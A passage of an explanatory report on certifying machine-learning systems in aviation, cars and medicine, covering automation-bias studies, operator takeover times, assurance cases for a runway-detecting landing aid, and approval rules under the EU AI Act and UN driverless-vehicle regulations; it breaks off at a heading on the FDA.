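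Professional experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The suggestions for 12 of the mammograms were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
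|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The suggestions in the study were wrong in about a quarter of cases, far more often than a certified product's would be, so the study does not show how often radiologists would be misled in practice. But it shows that a medical licence is weak evidence that a doctor will catch a wrong suggestion. Rarer errors might be even harder to catch, because users would have less reason to expect them.

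Telling operators they are responsible has had mixed results. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), a simulator study of professional pilots, found no significant effect from imposing accountability, though pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often.

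### Takeover times

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control at 70 miles per hour. The median time was 4.6 seconds when drivers had no other task and 6.1 seconds when they did. The slowest response took 25.7 seconds, in which the car would travel about 800 metres. These figures probably overstate the delay in an emergency, because the drivers had no urgent reason to respond. Even so, a designer should not base the warning time on the median driver, because some drivers take much longer.

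A quick response may also be a poor one. In *"Take over!"* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers with less time decided faster, but their manoeuvres were generally worse.

Drivers can also fail to intervene while watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. Then a stationary car or a rubbish bag appeared in the lane, and the automation did not avoid it. Twenty-one drivers (28 per cent) crashed with their eyes on the object. They had received instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road, but many had come to expect the car to handle the obstacle. A written test of the system's limits would not have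 identified these drivers, so a licence for supervising automation needs a practical test in which the automation fails unexpectedly.

### When explanations help

Explanations are supposed to help users tell good advice from bad. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 US hospital clinicians. The clinicians assessed written cases with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the patient's breathing failure. Some saw only the AI's predictions, and others also saw heat maps as explanations. Some predictions came from a model with a deliberate bias, such as diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

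| Help received | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Sound model | 75.9% |
| Sound model with heat maps | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heat maps | 64.0% |

The biased model's heat maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, which should have been a warning, but they improved accuracy by only about two percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

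Explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to judge the tone of reviews or answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked participants to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see the model's formula were worse at spotting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process. The participants had only seconds or minutes with each case, while an engineer reviewing a formula before approval would have longer.

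In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found a case where explanations did help. They had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes gave the wrong exit. In difficult mazes, participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze. In easy mazes, where participants could check the answer anyway, the explanation made little difference.

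This suggests that cockpit displays should show information the pilot can check quickly, such as an outline around a detected runway, which the pilot can compare with the view outside. A list of percentages for the factors behind the detection cannot be checked this way, and may just make the result look well founded.

### A licence for the AI itself

A regulator could examine an AI that does the work of a pilot or driver as it would examine a human, as Cummings proposed in *Adaptation of Human Licensing Examinations to the Certification of Autonomous Systems* (2019). Examiners don't need to know how a candidate's brain works, and likewise they would not need to trace an AI's weights to requirements. The regulator could also grant privileges in stages. A landing system might begin by advising pilots in daylight at ten airports, then land the aircraft under supervision, and gain access to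 night flights and more airports only after building a good record. Such graded privileges would define the authority under which the system operates, which the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) argues regulators must do in addition to certifying the machine.

The main objection is that a test result is weaker evidence of ability for a machine than for a person. An examiner can usually assume that a person who answers a question correctly can answer similar ones. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues replaced the correct option in 68 medical examination questions with "none of the other answers". The accuracy of six language models fell by about 9 to 38 percentage points. Doctors did not take the altered test, so some of the drop may be because the questions became harder, and newer models may do better. But the result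 casts doubt on how much an examination score shows about a model's medical reasoning.

An examination also leaves out abilities that people reliably have. No examiner checks whether a learner driver can tell a pedestrian from a picture of a pedestrian on the side of a bus. An examination for machines would have to test such abilities, and nobody has a complete list of them. The threat of losing a licence encourages people to drive carefully, but it has no effect on a model with frozen weights.

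Human drivers also make different mistakes from one another, while all copies of a model share the same flaws. If an unusual road sign confuses one driver in 1,000, about ten drivers in a fleet of 10,000 cars would misread it. If the cars all ran the same model, either none or all of them would misread it. Lohn considers this systemic risk a major reason to apply software standards instead of operator licences.

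An examiner cannot test every human driver in depth, but results for one copy of a model apply to all other copies on the same hardware. As Lohn also notes, this makes far more testing possible. A thousand copies running day and night in simulators for a year would complete 8.8 million hours. If none failed, this would support a claim of at most one failure in 2.9 million hours, which is well beyond the level C target but short of level B. The claim holds only if the simulated traffic is realistic.

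This reply largely answers the objection about short examinations, but the result is much more like statistical product testing than a driving test. Lohn considers licensing AI as an operator promising, but not a near-term solution. Graded privileges are the part most worth adopting now, because an authority can attach them to an ordinary product certificate.

### Credit for a trained operator

Safety standards already give credit for human intervention. Under the car industry's ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver can control it. These ratings determine the hazard's level, and D is the strictest. For the most severe and frequent hazards, Lohn gives the level as D if drivers can hardly control the failure, C if they normally can, and B if they easily can. The standard associates "normally" with at least 90 per cent of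 drivers and "easily" with at least 99 per cent.

In the test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues, only 72 per cent of drivers avoided a crash, so a developer could not claim the 90 per cent or the 99 per cent rating for that situation. To support the 90 per cent rating with 95 per cent confidence, a developer needs 29 randomly chosen drivers who all succeed. Supporting the 99 per cent rating with the same confidence takes 299. Lohn warns that drivers will contribute less to control as automation increases, which moves some functions to stricter levels.

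The developer also has to measure how often people catch errors while using the system. If a system misses one event in 1,000 and the operator catches 97 per cent of the misses, 3 events in 100,000 go undetected. If the operator catches 59 per cent, the rate Skitka and colleagues measured among users of the aid, 41 in 100,000 go undetected.

A trained operator can count as a safety measure if realistic trials, with failures the operator does not expect, support the claimed rate at which operators catch the system's errors. The operator also needs a source of information other than the system's own output, enough time for even slow operators to respond, and a safe action to take. A pilot who can see the runway and has fuel for another approach meets these conditions when a landing aid fails while the aircraft is still high enough to abandon the landing. A radiologist who must approve hundreds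 of AI results an hour probably does not. If the developer has no such evidence, naming a responsible person assigns blame but should not count as a safety measure.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was looking at a phone, and the car gave its only audible alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for lacking adequate safeguards against the complacency that automation produces.

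## Combining the evidence in one safety argument

A company with test results, proofs, a monitor and trained pilots must still show that together they make its system safe enough. It can do so with an assurance case, often called a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The case shows a reviewer what each piece of evidence is meant to support and where the reasoning has a gap, though it adds no new measurements.

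### The parts of an assurance case

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, trace the demand for an explicit argument to the 1970s and today's notations to the 1990s. Most notations draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. For a camera system that locates a runway, the parts could look like this:

- A *claim* is a statement that is true or false, such as "the system gives a wrong runway position on at most one approach in 2,000".
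- *Evidence* is a record of an observation or analysis, such as a test report.
- An *argument* explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, is enough to support a claim.
- The *context* states the conditions in which the claim holds, such as daylight and a particular camera.
- A *defeater* is a doubt that would defeat the claim if it proved correct.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds of defeater. An undercutting defeater is a fact that weakens the support for a claim, such as all the test images having come from a simulator. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as flight records showing a wrong position in one of every 500 approaches.

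### A runway detector for daylight approaches

Suppose a company builds a landing aid for small passenger aircraft. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in each camera image. Conventional software tracks the corners from image to image, calculates the aircraft's position and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct path. The aid never moves the controls, and pilots may use it only in daylight and clear air. Durand and colleagues describe a similar design, in which the network performs only one step, and satellite navigation and a radio landing system each provide a separate position.

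The hazard is misleading guidance, meaning a believable but wrong position with no warning. A blank display is much less dangerous, because the pilot knows that the guidance is missing. Suppose the safety assessment rates misleading guidance as major (level C), because a pilot who can see the runway will normally notice the error and climb away. The limit is then 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, or one event in 100,000 approaches if each flight lasts an hour. The company divides this limit between the detector and the monitor:

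1/2,000 (detector wrong) × 1/50 (monitor misses the error) = 1/100,000

A more severe rating would stop the project, at least in Europe. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will initially accept no machine learning at levels A or B. EASA also will not assign a lower level just because the learned component is a small part of a larger system.

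### The AMLAS method

The most detailed public method for building such a case comes from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages. Each ends with a reusable argument that the developer fills in:

1. *Scope.* The developer takes the safety requirements for the whole system and works out which ones the learned component must meet. For the landing aid, this gives the limit of one wrong position in 2,000 approaches.
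2. *Requirements.* Engineers translate that limit into terms that suit a model, such as a largest error in pixels for each corner. The requirements must always cover both performance and robustness.
3. *Data.* The developer states what makes the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and collects separate sets for development, internal tests and verification.
4. *Learning.* The team records why it chose this type of model and these settings.
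5. *Verification.* People who are sufficiently independent of the developers check every requirement with tests, formal verification or both. The developers never see the verification data.
6. *Deployment.* Engineers install the model, list the errors they expect from it, and show that the rest of the system can tolerate them.

Results from one stage can lead the team to redo work in another. If verification shows that the detector fails on wet runways, the team may have to collect more data or change a requirement. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, counts 34 items of evidence in a complete safety case.

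AMLAS covers only the learned component. It assumes that the system-level safety requirements are correct and leaves the evidence for that to the wider safety case. It also includes two claims without explaining how to support them: that the test computer represents the one in service, and that the mathematical model in a proof behaves like the trained model. Rounding and reordered additions can make the second claim false, so a developer who relies on proofs needs further evidence for it.

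### Seven claims and their evidence

The argument for the landing aid needs at least seven claims. The figures are illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence | What it establishes | What it assumes | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The requirements are right | Expert review; simulated approaches with errors at the permitted limit | Errors within the limit do not endanger the simulated aircraft | The simulator is realistic | That nobody has forgotten a condition |
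| The data are adequate | Counts for each condition; checks of labels; comparison with flight records | The data meet the written data requirements | Future flights resemble past ones | Coverage of rare combinations, such as low sun and a wet runway |
| The model meets its requirements | 6,000 test approaches without a failure; proofs around 500 images | At most one failure in 2,000 approaches, with 95% confidence; stable output under tiny pixel changes | The approaches are independent and typical | The result of any particular new approach |
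| The deployed code matches the model | Code review; the same inputs run on both versions | Correct arithmetic; close agreement on those inputs | The tools and libraries work correctly | Agreement on all other inputs |
| The hardware is reliable | Timing analysis; deliberate memory faults | Results arrive on time; the protections catch the faults introduced | The chip maker's data are correct | The response to other faults |
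| The monitor catches errors | 149 independent detector failures, all caught | At most one miss in 50, with 95% confidence | The failures resemble those in service | Errors that also deceive the monitor |
| The pilot can recover | Simulator trials with unexpected faults | How often the tested pilots noticed and climbed away in time | The trials resemble normal work | Alertness after months of reliable guidance |

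The claim about the monitor would be the hardest to support with published results. The three runway monitors that Dario and colleagues tested together missed about half of the detector's wrong results. If the landing aid's monitor missed half of the faulty approaches, the detector could be wrong on at most one approach in 50,000, and showing that would take about 150,000 test approaches. Valentin and colleagues' 2025 geometric check did better, but only against one kind of fault.

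### What a proof, a test and an explanation cover

The claim about the model rests on tests and proofs, and a developer might add an explanation. Each covers something different.

A proof covers only a stated set of inputs. For example, the set might contain every image made by raising or lowering each number in an original image by up to two brightness steps. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and each can then take up to five values, so the set contains up to 5¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ images. The proof holds for all of them, but if the original shows a dry runway, the proof does not cover images of that runway in rain.

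Tests provide evidence about the distribution of conditions they sample. The 6,000 approaches provide evidence about rain if it rained on a realistic share of them, but the measured failure rate is an average. A rate of one in 2,000 could mean that the detector fails every time on one runway in low morning sun and almost never anywhere else.

An explanation covers a single output and gives no failure rate.

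In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) argues that different kinds of guarantee have no common scale, so even a hundred explanations do not make up for missing tests. Tan also distinguishes whether a checker is correct from whether the property it checks captures the real requirement, two questions that developers easily confuse. For example, a verifier may correctly prove that no runway corner moves by more than two pixels, while the safety requirement concerns metres. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) note that the runway may be less than ten pixels wide at a distance of several kilometres. An error of more than two pixels can then shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres.

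A perception contract can connect a learned component's image inputs with the vehicle's physical behaviour by specifying what the component must deliver for the whole vehicle to stay safe. Engineers prove that the vehicle stays safe if the component meets the contract, and then test whether it does. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to automatic landing and identifies conditions, such as a low sun, that could make the landing unsafe. The proof and the tests together support the claim that the aircraft lands safely, but that claim still depends on how well the tests show that the component meets the contract.

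### The argument for interpretability

AMLAS includes interpretability only if it affects safety. Ward and Habli (2020) provide an argument for such cases in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems*. Its main claim is that the model is interpretable enough for its intended use. The developer supports this claim by showing that the explanation method and its format suit the time, setting and audience.

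Explanations of the landing aid's behaviour have at least three audiences: an engineer who can spend days looking for false cues, a pilot who has only seconds, and an accident investigator. An explanation that works for one may be useless to another, so the safety argument needs separate evidence for each. It also needs evidence that the engineer's explanation method is faithful to the model, which is usually the hardest evidence to produce.

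Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues offer evidence of this kind for a network that locates runway corners. They used images from two simulators and two satellite collections. They broke the network's internal activations into 512 patterns and classed a pattern as content if it behaved the same way across all four sources, and as style otherwise. For example, runway edges should count as content, and one simulator's colours as style. The network's final layer put almost all its weight on the content patterns.

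This is better evidence than a heat map because it concerns the whole model rather than one output. But "content" here means only patterns common to all four sources. If every source showed lights in front of the runway, a network that relied on the lights would pass the check.

### Side claims and the weight of evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 applies stricter rules to the reasoning. In a traditional case, smaller claims may only suggest the larger one. Bloomfield and Rushby want them to imply it wherever possible, which usually requires an additional statement they call a side claim.

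For the landing aid, the side claim that the seven claims cover every way the guidance could mislead a pilot is false. The system compares the image with stored runway coordinates, so a wrong coordinate would produce wrong guidance even if all seven claims were true. So would a camera that a mechanic had refitted at a slightly different angle. The company would have to add claims about the coordinate database and about maintenance, and could support both with conventional evidence.

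Wording claims precisely exposes other gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the claim that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system can satisfy that claim if nobody counts the failures in between. The company should therefore claim 6,000 consecutive approaches without a failure, with no approach left out of the count.

They also ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. If e is the evidence and c the claim, one measure of its weight is:

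[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Suppose the claim is that the detector relies on the runway itself, and the evidence is a heat map that highlights the runway's edges. An engineer might judge this map 90 per cent likely if the claim is true and 70 per cent if it is false, because some methods trace edges whatever the network does. The weight is 0.2/1.6, or about 0.13. A better experiment would erase everything except the runway and check whether the detected corners stay in place. If that result is 90 per cent likely when the claim is true and 10 per cent when it is false, the weight is 0.8. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend calculating the number, because the probabilities are guesses, but asking how likely the evidence is in each case is useful even if the answers are only "high" or "low".

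They consider a case finished when no credible doubt remains that would change its conclusion. Small doubts may remain if the developer has examined and consciously accepted them.

### From a false cue to a monitor

One finding can strengthen several claims. For example, on one test approach the detector might place the near end of the runway 400 metres too close to the aircraft, which would lead the pilot to touch down short of the runway.

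1. A heat map of that image highlights the approach lights, a long row of lamps on the ground before the runway. This is only a hypothesis.
2. Engineers erase the lights from this image and 200 others and run the network again. If the near corners move in most of them, the network relies on the lights.
3. The company adds approach lights to the operational design domain, with the values "on", "off" and "none", and requires a minimum number of recorded approaches for each.
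4. After retraining, testers use new approaches and report the failure rate separately for each value.
5. The monitor compares the length of the detected runway with the database. A 2,000-metre runway that appears to be 2,400 metres long triggers a warning.
6. The assurance case records the original doubt and the evidence that answered it, so that a later reviewer can check whether the answer still holds after an update.

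The heat map by itself supported no claim about safety, but it led to better evidence for the data, the model and the monitor.

Findings about a network's internals can also be used directly as a monitor. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues built one that uses 34 of the 512 patterns to check whether the network has found enough runway features in the current image. Given a random pair of one acceptable and one unacceptable image, it ranked them correctly 96 per cent of the time. They made the test set artificially, so the figure may be lower in flight.

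### Shared weaknesses and double counting

The same links can make all the evidence fail together. Suppose the operational design domain does not mention parallel runways, and every recording shows a single runway. At an airport with parallel runways, the detector may mark the corners of the wrong one. The problem is realistic, because Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues had to resolve ambiguity between left, right and centre runways in their own images before training.

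None of the evidence about the network would reveal the mistake. The data meet their requirements, the tests contain no second runway, and the proofs hold around the images the developer chose. The code reproduces the model exactly. A heat map highlights real runway edges, and the runway is plausible enough to pass the geometric monitor. Only the pilot or a comparison with satellite navigation could reveal the mistake, because neither depends on the recordings.

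Shared data cause a similar problem. If one simulator supplied the training images, the test images and the monitor's normal ranges, an unrealistic feature of its runways would affect all three. A second network trained on the same images would add little. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models, which found that their errors were substantially correlated, including between models from different providers.

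Developers can also count the same evidence twice. The 6,000 approaches may yield an average failure rate, a separate rate for each kind of light and a generalisation bound, but all three are calculated from one data set. It is less obvious when developers count the pilot's vigilance twice. The safety assessment rated misleading guidance as major because the pilot will normally notice it. If the company also assumed that pilots catch nine errors in ten, and therefore allowed the detector ten times as many failures, it would be using the pilot's vigilance both to lower the severity and to relax the failure limit.

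### Why confidence cannot simply be multiplied

Bloomfield and Rushby allow multiplying the claims' probabilities only if the claims are independent and together imply the conclusion. With 99 per cent confidence in each of the seven claims, the product is 0.99⁷, or about 93 per cent.

In practice, an assessor usually judges each claim assuming that the operational design domain is complete, so multiplying the confidence in the seven claims leaves out any doubt about that shared assumption. If the assessor is only 90 per cent confident that the domain is complete, and an omission would defeat the case, overall confidence is 0.9 × 0.99⁷, or about 84 per cent.

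The error is larger when the assessor multiplies the doubts left by two pieces of evidence for the same claim. If tests and an internal analysis each leave a 5 per cent doubt that the detector is good enough, multiplying them gives 0.25 per cent. But if 4 of those 5 percentage points come from the same possible flaw in the data, the remaining doubt is at least 4 per cent, which is sixteen times as large.

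A safer rule is to add the doubts instead. Seven claims with 5 per cent doubt each leave at most 35 per cent doubt in the conclusion, however the claims depend on each other, as long as the list of claims is complete. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes this rule as relatively pessimistic and most suitable for small arguments with high confidence in each part. With 500 supporting claims at 99.9 per cent confidence each, the rule guarantees only 50 per cent confidence in the conclusion.

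More elaborate formulas have not solved the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review by Graydon and Holloway of 12 proposals for calculating confidence in assurance cases. The reviewers got implausible results from every proposal by slightly changing its own examples. Another method counts resolved doubts, so a case with 18 of 20 doubts resolved scores 18|20. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that this method does not define how much confidence each resolved doubt adds. A developer could score 18|20 by resolving 18 trivial doubts while leaving the question of parallel runways open.

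It is better for a reviewer to decide whether the argument is valid before using numbers to find its weakest part. The separate calculation of failure rates for the detector and the monitor is still necessary.

### Confirmation bias and the difficulty of review

The best-known criticism of assurance cases is that they require people to argue for a conclusion they already want. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety, and recommended that they try to show that it is unsafe instead.

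The loss of a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, supports her concern. It caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had missed the danger and that the people involved had already assumed the aircraft was safe. About 40 per cent of the hazards in the contractor's work were still marked as open. The accident is strong evidence that a safety case can fail badly, but we can't tell from one accident whether a checklist would have done better.

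Cases are also hard to assess because of their size. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses two industrial examples, a 317-element case for a car's adaptive cruise control and a 506-element case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. At ten minutes per element, a reviewer would need 84 hours to read the second, without checking any of the evidence behind it.

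Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern. Outside reviewers are a good defence, they say, but usually arrive late. They therefore want developers to search for defeaters throughout the project and record each one with its answer. A separate team can also write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe and needs only one strong defeater to succeed. A team whose job was to show how the landing aid could mislead a pilot would be much more likely to think of parallel runways.

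This reply is sensible, but *Assurance 2.0* reports no experiment in which recording defeaters reduced bias, and it leaves the value of countercases to be evaluated later. Developers can also come to follow the method as a formality. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and of numerical scores that create an illusion of rigour. It asks developers to record why they raised each doubt and especially why they dismissed it.

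Language models can supply more objections. The 2026 work on the two industrial cases examines 171 AI-generated defeaters. One is that nobody had analysed the internal workings of the cruise control's radar and machine-learning system, so its failures might be unpredictable. This is fair but applies to almost any neural network, whereas a useful defeater would name a condition in which this system fails.

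Setting criteria in advance also limits wishful thinking. In a trial on the structural analysis of an aircraft wing part, Tan set the criteria before the run. The calculated stresses looked favourable, but the evidence that the calculation was precise enough did not meet its criterion, so the result did not count as a pass and went to an engineer for judgement. A company could likewise decide before its 6,000 approaches what it will do if one fails.

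A safety argument is easier to make for a small function. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a level D neural network by Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company gave the FAA a paper on the network's design, operating conditions, data, training and test results. The company and the FAA then agreed in an approved document how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The agreement covers the method of compliance. A wrong altitude recommendation is also much less severe than a wrong runway position.

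### Reusable templates for AI systems

A template gives developers a ready-made structure for the argument and can remind them of claims they might forget. AMLAS contains one for each of its stages. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) added templates for hazard analysis, learned sensors and safety monitors, and a general one for defeaters.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, extend the idea to generative and agentic AI. They argue that traditional cases suit such systems poorly because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, often have no agreed right answer to test against, and may depend on a supplier that changes the model without notice. They classify claims, arguments and evidence into types, and offer four patterns:

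- *Discovery* builds the case around abilities and failures that tests reveal after training.
- *Marginal risk* compares the system with the people or software it replaces when no correct answer is available.
- *Continuous evolution* identifies what needs new evidence after an update.
- *Threshold* accepts a risk if a measured value stays below a stated limit.

The threshold pattern suits the landing aid, which has a limit of one wrong position in 2,000 approaches. The pattern for updates suits it too. If the company retrains the network, it needs new evidence for the model, the deployed code and the monitor, but it can keep much of the evidence about the processor. The other two patterns matter less here than for general-purpose models, because the detector has one narrow task and surveyors can measure where a runway's corners are.

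Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with a government system that evaluates tenders, so the approach has not yet been applied to a hazard like misleading guidance close to the ground. A template can also spread an omission to the companies that use it. If a widely used template for runway detectors left out parallel runways, every company that filled it in correctly could miss the same hazard.

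## Approval and later changes in cars, medicine and AI law

A safety argument doesn't entitle a company to sell a product until somebody accepts it. An aviation authority reviews the evidence for an aircraft type before the type enters service. Cars, medical devices and other AI systems have different rules about who decides, what evidence is needed, and what happens when the maker retrains the model.

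### Who approves the product

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which ISO/IEC's vocabulary calls a declaration. They can then sell the vehicles without anyone's permission. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, buys some of the cars, tests them and can order a recall. In the European Union, a national authority must approve each vehicle type before sale, usually after a test laboratory has examined a sample vehicle. The other member states then accept that approval.

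Having an authority run a test does not necessarily make the test better. The 2024 US standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, includes tests for false braking at 80 km/h, or about 22 metres per second. These tests would miss the braking network's false stops above 23 metres per second, whether the carmaker or an authority ran them.

Medical devices need outside approval in both the US and the EU. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has three routes. Under the 510(k) route, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval (PMA) is for the highest-risk devices. In the EU, a notified body assesses all but the lowest-risk devices. Notified bodies are testing organisations, often private companies, that national authorities designate and supervise.

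| Product | Who decides before sale | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Aviation authority | Evidence that the design meets the agreed requirements |
| Car, United States | The maker | Its own tests against federal standards |
| Car, EU | National authority | Tests and documents for a sample vehicle |
| Medical device, United States | FDA | Comparison with an existing device, or separate evidence of safety and effectiveness |
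| Medical device, EU | Notified body in most cases | Quality system and technical file |
| High-risk AI system, EU | The provider or a notified body, depending on the use | Quality system and technical documentation |

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has two groups of high-risk systems. The first consists of uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers. The second consists of products that already have their own safety laws, such as surgical robots with AI safety components. These examples come from *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law.

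The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the assessment procedures under the EU AI Act. For most of the listed uses, the provider checks its own quality system and documentation against the Act, a procedure called internal control. Providers of biometric systems may choose internal control only if they have fully applied official technical standards, and otherwise need a notified body. A medical device with an AI safety component goes through the usual procedure for medical devices, with the Act's requirements added.

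Cars and aircraft are in a separate part of the Act's list of product laws, and legislators have to write the AI requirements into each sector's rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved machinery into this part. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would do the same for medical devices.

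The amendments also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under existing product laws to apply for designation under the Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI safety components in products such as medical devices |
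| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

If a company sells the first unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without a new assessment, but a significant design change makes all the duties apply. This gives companies a reason not to retrain an older system, even when retraining would improve it.

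Levy and Perl object that providers largely certify themselves, which is a fair criticism for hiring and credit scoring but much less so for medical devices. They also object that neither the Act nor its American and Chinese counterparts set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, and this applies to all three uses. A notified body can confirm that a provider measured its error rate properly, but the Act contains no figure to compare that rate with.

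### Four standards for one braking failure

Carmakers use several standards to organise their safety evidence. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, and ISO 21448 covers those that arise without a fault. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both to AI, with requirements for data, training and the argument that a trained component is safe. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a whole autonomous product.

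Suppose an automated car fails to brake for a pedestrian at dusk. Investigators might find any of these causes:

| Cause | Standard | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| A memory fault changed a weight | ISO 26262 | Protected memory and deliberate fault tests |
| The camera cannot distinguish a dark coat from a dark road | ISO 21448 | A search for such conditions, then tests or limits on use |
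| The training recordings contained few pedestrians at dusk | ISO/PAS 8800 | Data requirements and checks that the data meet them |
| Nobody had planned who would clean the camera in a car without a driver | UL 4600 | A safety case that includes maintenance and operation |

The second and third causes can overlap, because better recordings might help the network use faint differences between the coat and the road. A company therefore can't treat the standards separately. Andreasyan and colleagues add a fifth standard, ISO/SAE 21434, for cybersecurity. They also describe cars in which one computer runs perception software at level B and braking software at level D, so the designer must prevent a fault in the perception software from interfering with the braking software.

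None of these standards specifies how often a detector may miss a pedestrian. Under UL 4600, an assessor checks whether the company has considered a long list of hazards and argued each point well, so the result depends heavily on the assessor.

### The UN rules on automated driving

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because countries approve cars differently. A UN Regulation serves countries with type approval, which accept each other's decisions. A Global Technical Regulation also suits countries with self-certification, but it isn't binding in a country until that country writes it into its own law.

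The proposed Global Technical Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, requires manufacturers to do four things:

- run a safety management system
- validate the vehicle in simulation, on a test track and on real roads
- write a safety case showing that the system can perform the whole driving task safely
- monitor the vehicles in service and report what happens

UN News (2026) reports that auditors examine the safety management system over the vehicle's whole life and that simulators must meet credibility criteria. Credibility matters because a simulator that draws pedestrians too clearly would make the detector seem more accurate than it is.

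The rules contain no single performance threshold, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) noted of the draft. At a March 2026 session recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the drafts relied more on the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

There is a good statistical reason for this. At the US rate of roughly one road death per 80 million miles, a company would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would need almost two and a half years, and any major software update would raise doubt about whether the earlier miles still counted as evidence. The disadvantage of relying on a safety case is that two authorities may judge the same case differently. Where countries recognise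 each other's approvals, a manufacturer could take a weak case to the more lenient authority.

*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as the beginning of a framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

### The FDA's plan for future changes

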